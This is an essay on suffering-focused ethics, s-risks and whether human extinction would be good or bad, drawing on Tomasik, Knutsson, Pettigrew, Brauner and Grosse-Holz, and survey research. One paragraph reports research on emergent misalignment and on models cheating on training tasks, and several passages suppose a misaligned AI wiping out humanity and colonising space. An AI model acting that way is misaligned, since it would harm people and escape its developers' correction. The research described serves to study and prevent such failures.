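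Wild animals would still suffer if humans disappeared. In *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering* (2015), Magnus Vinding, co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that humanity can minimise suffering only by engaging with the world, not by opting out of it. In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering* (2021), he adds that the antinatalist David Benatar counts the harm people do to animals by destroying their habitat, but not the animal births that the lost habitat prevents. If most wild animals have bad lives, having fewer people could mean more suffering.

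However, human extinction would also end animal farming. DiGiovanni reports that people killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020. Vinding says his analysis of these effects is incomplete, so the balance is uncertain. Still, extinction would remove the only species on Earth that could deliberately help wild animals.

Intelligent life might also evolve again if humans went extinct. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, Tomasik notes that Earth may support complex life for another billion years, and that evolution took about 400 million years to get from insects to humans. But he estimates only about a 10% chance that another species would replace humans and colonise space, because evolution would have to repeat some improbable steps.

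If humanity went extinct, aliens might colonise the space it left empty. In Tomasik's simple model of this, colonisation causes 0.5 units of suffering under humane values and 1 unit under aliens. If humane values were sure to prevail, human expansion would cause less expected suffering whenever the chance of aliens coming instead was above 50%. But if there is also a 50% chance that a rogue AI or ruthless competition takes over Earth's expansion and causes 1 unit, the expected suffering from expansion is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the chance of aliens would have to exceed 75%. Tomasik finds that much confidence hard to justify. The possibility of aliens makes him less sure that human expansion would be bad, but does not persuade him that it would be good.

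AI changes the comparison much more, because a system that wiped out humanity would probably still colonise space to pursue its own goals. Like Daniel, Tomasik thinks that even a paperclip maximiser might create many sentient beings, such as robots to run its mines and factories. Human extinction through AI could therefore lead to far more suffering than Earth has ever contained. Tomasik allows that some of these systems might cause less suffering than a human-controlled AI would.

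In a 2015 note, Tomasik withdrew his earlier support for reducing extinction risks that don't come from AI, because some of those risks might end humanity outright rather than only cause conflict. He called extinction risks from AI "a very different matter", so for him the case for preventing extinction depends heavily on what would come after it.

### Why hostility would backfire

Tomasik says that negative utilitarians should never support a catastrophe, even if it would reduce suffering in the long run, because too many other people care deeply about preventing disasters. He also thinks that opponents of space colonisation are unlikely to stop it, and that those who keep developing the technology will end up with most of the world's power. He therefore thinks it is better to bargain with them, accepting their expansion in return for protections against suffering.

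Suppose, for illustration, that outright opposition has a 0.1% chance of preventing all the suffering at stake, while a bargain has a 50% chance of preventing a tenth of it. The bargain prevents 5% of the suffering in expectation, fifty times as much as opposition does.

Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both exploit. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies were never the first to stop cooperating. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers shouldn't be the first to turn against supporters of space colonisation, though they may withdraw cooperation for a time if they get nothing in return. He also worries that a few violent people can discredit a whole cause. Reddit closed its efilist forum after the Palm Springs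 bombing, which is consistent with this concern.

Vinding argues that future conflicts are among the main ways the worst outcomes might come about. Anyone who tried to impose an empty future would add to that danger, whatever their bargaining power. Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, likewise advise people with suffering-focused values to cooperate closely with those who work to prevent extinction.

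These reasons are strong because everyone has to live among people who disagree. They would not apply to Smart's imaginary ruler if his weapon ended all sentient life, because he would need no allies and would leave behind no wild animals or AI. To forbid that act, a person needs a further principle, such as a right not to be killed. Tomasik gives some weight to moral uncertainty, because people who might be wrong about ethics have reason to preserve a society that can reflect on it. But he doubts that future society will be so reflective.

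### Trying to prevent the worst futures

Both organisations try to make the worst futures less likely, whoever ends up in control. Their work partly overlaps with ordinary AI safety. In a 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel gave the toy example of ensuring that a superintelligent AI would shut down after 1,000 years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would prevent long-lasting s-risks. DiGiovanni argues that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. A cruel ruler could use an obedient system, and a disobedient one might create no suffering.

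The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes experiments on malicious personas in language models. The group's researchers contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to act maliciously in unrelated situations. They also led work on inoculation prompting, in which training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a general habit. Researchers at Anthropic found that the technique helps when models learn to cheat on training tasks. This work is relevant to s-risks because a powerful and spiteful system might cause suffering on purpose. The experiments show that developers can produce malicious behaviour by accident, but they provide little evidence of how likely astronomical suffering is.

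The group's other main project is to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. For this, the group studies safe Pareto improvements, changes in how parties bargain that leave each of them at least as well off as before, however the bargaining turns out. For example, two systems might agree that if talks fail, they will settle the dispute by a simulated contest instead of a real war. For 2026, the group planned to turn the idea into specific requests to AI companies.

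The Center for Reducing Suffering pays more attention to values and institutions. Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* has chapters on moral advocacy, better politics and emerging technologies. One aim is to extend moral concern to all sentient beings, because people could otherwise overlook vast suffering in animals or machines. Even this might backfire, and the Center's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), a collection by Vinding, includes a piece called "Moral circle expansion might increase future suffering".

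According to the page announcing its *Essay contest* on space expansion, the Center for Reducing Suffering had about three full-time staff by December 2026 and was trying to raise $100,000 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance. It also planned to start a working group on s-risks and AI governance in January 2027.

### Knutsson's limit on preventing extinction

Some suffering-focused researchers think that human survival would probably be worse than extinction. Knutsson (2021) guesses that human extinction is less bad than the other realistic possibilities, though he supports only non-violent action. He means extinction without direct replacement by enhanced or artificial beings, so his guess doesn't cover an AI takeover. He also lists the effects on wild animals among the questions that need more research.

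Knutsson's later paper, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), makes a more careful argument that doesn't depend on this guess or on the negative utilitarianism he defended in 2019. It lists his affiliations as Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering. The argument starts from the premise that exposing other people to a risk requires justification. The risk is harder to justify when the possible harm is great, when they haven't consented, and when somebody else stands to benefit. It is harder still when the benefit is "pure", meaning that it doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, a driver may put pedestrians at slightly greater risk to hurry an injured person to hospital and prevent chronic pain, but not merely to make someone's pleasure more intense.

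Knutsson then considers why people want to prevent extinction. One reason is to prevent the deaths and suffering of those now alive. He would treat these like any other mass death, so ten billion deaths are worse than ten million, but the end of the species is not a separate moral concern. Another reason is the happiness of future people, which he regards as a pure benefit at best. Pursuing it exposes other future people to the risk of extreme suffering, and the victims would get nothing in return, because a wonderful future and a terrible one would contain different individuals. People also value humanity's culture and knowledge, but Knutsson doubts that these have value beyond what they do for individuals.

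He concludes that people should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that reduce s-risks, or at least don't increase them. Avoiding great wars and some AI safety mechanisms would qualify. He also suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences, which would relieve suffering now and might discourage later wars.

The argument about future happiness is strong, and it works even if happiness has real value. The limit is harder to defend where existing lives are at stake. Saving eight billion people from death is not a pure benefit, so Knutsson's own example of the drive to hospital suggests that it could justify some added risk to others. He could answer that astronomical suffering is far worse than a traffic accident. But then whether a measure is justified depends on how much it raises the risk, and a ban on any increase would be too strict.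 His word "generally" leaves some room for exceptions. The rule would also be difficult to follow because, as DiGiovanni notes, the chance of an s-risk may depend on factors that nobody alive can predict.

### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to remove suffering without ending sentient life. Since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he has argued that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient creatures, including wild animals. Vinding (2020) devotes a chapter of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* to this "abolitionist project". Only intelligent agents could carry it out, so anyone who shares the aim has a reason to want humanity, or some capable successor, to survive. The plan resembles Metzinger's Scenario 2, except that Metzinger doubted whether even a superintelligence could free wild animals from suffering.

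Pearce also speaks of "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve suffering on other planets. Tomasik points out that nobody has found alien life, that any such life might not be sentient, and that people might not support the missions. He also expects space colonisation to increase total suffering even if people rescued every alien animal. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that used much more of that energy could run vastly more minds, some of which might suffer.

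Anyone who gives independent weight to happiness would rank a world that had abolished suffering and kept its joys above an empty one. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks any acceptable moral theory must do the same. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?* correctly responds that suffering-focused views differ, but strict negative utilitarianism fails Chappell's test because it ranks any two worlds without suffering equally. It also counts any suffering on the way to Pearce's world against his plan. If a painless and certain route to an empty future existed, a strict negative utilitarian would reject Pearce's plan over even a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe.

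Pearce's plan looks better when the alternative is human extinction, because other sentient life would remain. Suppose wild animals would suffer 100 units if humans disappeared. Suppose also that the plan would end all suffering after another 10 units, but carries some chance of a catastrophe causing a million units. The plan's expected suffering is below 100 units only if that chance is below 0.009%, or about one in 11,000. If the catastrophe would cause only 1,000 units, the chance would have to be below about 9%.

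This assumes that a world without humans carries no such risk. If an AI system killed humanity and went on to colonise space, the chance of catastrophe might be at least as high as under Pearce's plan, and a strict negative utilitarian would then have reason to prefer the plan.

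## Is the long-term future likely to be good? Estimates and public intuitions since 2018

Pearce's plan is worth trying only if the chance of catastrophe is small enough, and much the same is true of human survival. For anyone who counts happiness as well as suffering, whether an empty future would be better depends on how much of each a populated one is likely to contain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) try to estimate these amounts in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They add up the welfare of all sentient beings and count the creation of happy beings as good. They assume that nearly all the welfare at stake lies in futures where humans or their successors colonise space, since those futures would contain by far the most beings.

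### Extrapolating from the present

Suppose first that today's civilisation simply spread to other planets. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals live on factory farms and probably have bad lives, and most wild animals belong to small species whose young usually die soon after birth. Whether total welfare is positive therefore depends on how much small animals count. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, it is positive if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a person's neurons counts a ten-thousandth as much as a person under the first rule, but a hundredth as much under the second. Nobody knows which rule is right, if either is, and other uncertain assumptions in the model could also reverse the result.

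### What future agents will want

Their main argument is that whoever controls the future, whether people, their descendants or AI systems, will have powerful technology, so what they want will matter more than how animals and people live now. Their values could match the ones we would hold after careful reflection, be unrelated to ours, or be the reverse of ours, so that they aimed at what we think is bad. If future agents reflect on ethics, they will have more time, knowledge and intelligence for it than we do, which makes some agreement likely. If their values drift at random, those values will probably end up unrelated to ours, because there are vastly more ways to differ from a set of values than to invert it.

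Values that have nothing to do with suffering can still cause a great deal of it. People built factory farms because they wanted meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that similar side effects could be devastating. But they expect deliberate effects to be larger, because a mind designed to be happy would produce much more happiness from the same resources than a mind designed for work would produce suffering by accident. They also think far more agents would want to create happy minds than miserable ones.

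This step depends on quantities that nobody can measure. Suppose future agents spend 1% of their resources on minds designed for happiness and 99% on working minds that suffer. If each unit of resources produces 100 units of happiness in the happy minds and one unit of suffering in the working minds, happiness exceeds suffering by 100 to 99. If the happy minds produced only 50 units, or if suffering counted twice as much, the future would be bad on balance. The authors conclude only that space colonisation looks good on most views that add up welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them, and bad on strongly suffering-focused views.

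### Leaving the decision to later generations

People who are unsure whether the long-term future will be good might still want humanity to survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to colonise space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth little. Descendants could use it only if they understood the consequences, cared about them, and could stop every group that wanted to leave. People that wise and well organised would probably colonise space fairly well anyway. The agents most likely to fill it with suffering, such as a misaligned AI system, would not hold back. In a model where the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth 0.07.

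They put more weight on side effects. Efforts to prevent pandemics and nuclear war also prevent disasters that humanity would survive in a worse state, with less cooperation and perhaps a reckless race to build AI. They estimate that this adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. They also think other civilisations might replace humanity and do worse. Even on the most sceptical moral view they could construct, they judge work against extinction to be roughly neutral, and preventing extinction by misaligned AI to be probably good, since such a system would colonise space too.

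### DiGiovanni's objections

DiGiovanni disputes nearly every premise of this case, beginning with the assumption that enough happiness can make up for any suffering. By total welfare, a world of a million people with a welfare of 100 each, a total of 10⁸, is worse than one where ten million people have a welfare of −100 and two billion have a welfare of 1. The second world's total is −10⁹ + 2 × 10⁹ = 10⁹, ten times as high, although ten million of its people are in misery and the rest are barely happy. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering twice the weight doesn't avoid it, because adding another billion barely happy people restores the result. DiGiovanni therefore favours lexical threshold views. These have problems too, as Ord's series of pains showed, and DiGiovanni asks longtermists to take them seriously without being certain of them.

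Another objection is that future people may keep something like Metzinger's existence bias however long they think about ethics, because evolution and culture both favour those who reproduce. If so, their agreement with our values would not show that the future was good. This is a fair reason for doubt, but evolution also gave animals a strong aversion to pain, which might explain suffering-focused intuitions just as well.

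DiGiovanni's argument about powerless beings is stronger. A 1921 prediction that moral progress would soon reduce the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to grow enormously. People may find artificial minds even stranger than animals, and so sympathize with them less. Another danger is that humans will spread wildlife beyond Earth. Even a 0.0001% chance that they would populate a million planets with wild animals, or simulate as many, adds as much expected wild-animal suffering as Earth contains. The probability is invented, but the example shows why someone strongly focused on suffering can't dismiss such scenarios as unlikely.

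Even people who don't give suffering special weight have a reason to doubt that the future will be good. Many of them think that a very good life requires several things together, such as happiness, knowledge, freedom and real relationships, while intense pain is bad by itself. A future that lacked one of these ingredients might then contain little of value but still plenty that is bad. This objection applies to anyone who would refuse to spend life in a machine that produced pleasant experiences, but not to classical utilitarians, who think happiness is good by itself and value nothing else.

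Brauner and Grosse-Holz disagree with DiGiovanni about whether humans would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than their expansion would cause, because they assume different ratios, neither based on data. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on aims we would share as on opposite ones, and calculate that rescues would then prevent more suffering than expansion caused. DiGiovanni allows a ratio of ten to one at most, at which expansion would cause more suffering than rescues prevented.

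DiGiovanni accepts that work against extinction often promotes cooperation, but points out that people who want more cooperation could promote it directly. Moral uncertainty doesn't clearly favour survival either. Someone who is sure of negative utilitarianism should become less opposed to human expansion after considering other views, but someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should become more opposed. DiGiovanni gives much the same reasons as Tomasik for not hastening extinction, but concludes that preventing s-risks is a better use of effort than preventing extinction.

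### MacAskill on surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, is cautiously optimistic about the long-term future in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His main reason, which resembles Brauner and Grosse-Holz's, is that people often pursue good things because they are good, but rarely pursue bad things because they are bad. Vinding objects that MacAskill passes over the prior question of whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering at all. If it can't, a future with more happiness than suffering might still not be good.

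In essays published from 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation, MacAskill put less emphasis on survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve on average only 10% of the value it could. The expected loss from extinction is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the possible value, while the expected loss from falling short after surviving is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, 36 times as much. MacAskill mainly worries about missing a much better future, and DiGiovanni about terrible ones, but both have reason to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

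### Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

Even if the future will probably be good, it might be wrong to gamble on it. Longtermists, who regard improving the very long-term future as a key moral priority, usually assume that people should choose whatever has the greatest expected value. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that a theory of what is good doesn't determine how to choose under uncertainty, and that people may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

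He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *R* of the chance of doing at least that well. This gives ordinary expected value if *R*(*p*) = *p*, while *R*(*p*) = *p*² makes the chooser risk-averse.

Suppose survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 60 − 40 = +20, which makes it better than extinction. But a risk-averse chooser who squares the probability of the good future would value survival at −100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28, and so would prefer extinction. This person would prefer survival only if the chance of a good future were above about 71%.

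Pettigrew's own model uses far more lopsided odds. The probability of a happy future lasting a billion years is one in 100,000, that of an equally long miserable one is one in ten million, and a middling future is by far the most likely. The person choosing is only moderately risk-averse, with *R*(*p*) = *p*¹·⁵, and would accept seeing 35 new species of bird for certain in place of a 50% chance of seeing 100. Although the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the formula gives the miserable one nearly five times as much weight. As a result, a donation to a charity seeking a peaceful end to humanity ranks above one to a charity that prevents extinction.

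Pettigrew finds that this ranking holds under many changes to the model, including any change in the probability of extinction. But it depends on the happy future being very improbable, because raising a tiny probability to the power of 1.5 reduces it to almost nothing. If the happy future had a probability of 10% and the miserable one 0.1%, the happy future would still be a hundred times as likely, but it would get about 21 times as much weight as the miserable one, and preventing extinction would rank higher. Optimists can therefore accept the theory of risk while rejecting the probabilities used in the model.

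Ord has argued that people owe it to earlier generations to carry on what they began. Pettigrew answers that earlier generations wanted humanity to continue in a good condition, not in misery.

His second argument extends the conclusion to people who aren't risk-averse. In his example, a leader is roped to seven other hikers and can't consult them about a dangerous climb. Three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because choices that might harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Mogensen notes that Buchak applies a similar default especially to decisions that mostly affect future people. Most people are risk-averse, so Pettigrew infers that everyone may have to choose cautiously on humanity's behalf. Many readers will think this shows that something is wrong with the longtermist's premises. Pettigrew remains neutral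 about what to conclude and doesn't say that anyone should act on the argument.

### Making survival safer instead

*The Monist* published Pettigrew's paper in 2024 together with a reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. In it, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that people should adopt the risk attitudes of those they affect. They suggest that the hikers' leader should turn back because it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This explanation also fits cases where Pettigrew's principle needs an exception. For example, it is fine to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its cash value, even if the friend might dislike gambling.

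A further problem is that present choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who could have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later, who would certainly have a fairly good one. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude to risk would favour having waited, while the second's would favour having taken the gamble. The principle therefore implies that the parent chose wrongly, whichever child they have.

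In their most important reply, they grant that risk aversion is justified but argue that someone who fears a miserable future can try to make it good, which is better than causing extinction. In the 60/40 example, moving ten percentage points from the bad future to extinction raises the risk-weighted value from −28 to −15, while moving them to the good future raises it to −2. Moving two more points to the good future would make survival better than extinction.

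Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that causing extinction would be easier than preventing misery, because voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and violent attempts could leave survivors in a worse world. This is a strong objection to Pettigrew's practical conclusion, but not to his claim that a risk-averse person could rank an empty future above a gamble on survival.

### How much happiness people think a world needs

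These estimates all depend on how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021) asked 5,776 people about this and related questions in nine online experiments. In the first, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. On average, they said about 76% would have to be happy, or roughly three people for each unhappy one, for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't.

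Torture may be more intense than falling in love. In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues therefore told participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and equal in intensity. The average fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%, which is the answer a classical utilitarian would give.

A third experiment varied the intensity of happiness and suffering on a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. The last column below shows the share of people who would have to be happy for happiness and suffering to cancel out, if "mild" means one point and "extreme" means 100.

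| Happiness | Suffering | Average share of happy people required | Share at which the totals balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 50% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 50% |

Participants took intensity into account, but far too little for their answers to be a reliable guide to how much happiness morally outweighs suffering. On average, they would accept a world where 18% of people suffered as badly as anyone can imagine and the other 82% felt slightly better than neutral. Yet they wanted 62% of people to be in bliss to make up for barely noticeable suffering.

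The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. The usual wording produced a median of three to four happy people for each unhappy one. When a pilot study asked how many times more happy people there would have to be, the median was 8.5. Another pilot asked about a new world with ten people who generally suffered, and how many generally happy people it would need before participants would press a button to create it. The median was 1,000, or a hundred happy people for each suffering one.

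The economist Stijn Bruers raised a further doubt in one of two reviews that Reinstein summarised for The Unjournal, a group that commissions public evaluations of research. Participants said how many happy people would make a world positive, but nobody asked them how many unhappy people would make it negative. They might want a clear majority before calling a world either positive or negative, in which case they don't weigh suffering more heavily than happiness. The second reviewer objected to statements about what "people believe", because an average of conflicting moral views may be a view that nobody holds.

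### Adding people to an empty world

Two of the experiments tested the idea that creating happy people is neutral. In one, participants imagined adding a single person to a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. In the other, the world contained either ten billion such people or nobody. Participants rated the change from 1, much worse, to 7, much better, with 4 meaning equally good.

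Adding an extremely happy person to the empty world scored 5.64 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 2.38, almost equally far from the midpoint. In the world of ten billion, the scores were 4.74 and 3.14, closer to the midpoint but still roughly symmetrical. So even when nobody else existed who could benefit, participants didn't share Benatar's view that nothing is lost when a happy person never exists. Similarly, in an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, only 15% of respondents thought that a couple deciding whether to have a child should consider the child's possible suffering but not its possible happiness.

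Wording could change this result as well. In a pilot study about pressing a button on a machine that creates people, participants rated creating a happy person only 4.4 and creating an unhappy one 1.4. Those ratings are close to the asymmetry that did not appear in the main experiments. Reinstein searched for later studies of the same questions and found none.

The last four experiments compared whole populations. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion, even though the instructions ruled out overcrowding and shortages. If that preference is sincere, the astronomical numbers in arguments for space colonisation may do little to persuade the public. Participants also cared about average happiness. They even judged a miserable population to be better with extra people who were slightly less miserable, because the additions raised the average.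 They rejected that principle when the researchers stated it in general terms, and they gave more weight to total happiness when encouraged to reflect.

Such reversals are a good reason not to judge the value of an empty future by majority opinion. The surveys are more useful for testing philosophers' claims that everyone finds a premise obvious. The claim that happy lives add nothing of value is evidently not obvious to everyone, and neither is the claim that happiness and suffering count equally.

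People also answer differently when asked what to do rather than what is good. In a small study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 participants considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All refused, and all but one said that no number of people enjoying the pleasure would change their minds. In preliminary work, Caviola and colleagues found that people required more happiness to create a world than to call it good. Someone can therefore think a populated world is better than an empty one and still be unwilling to create it.
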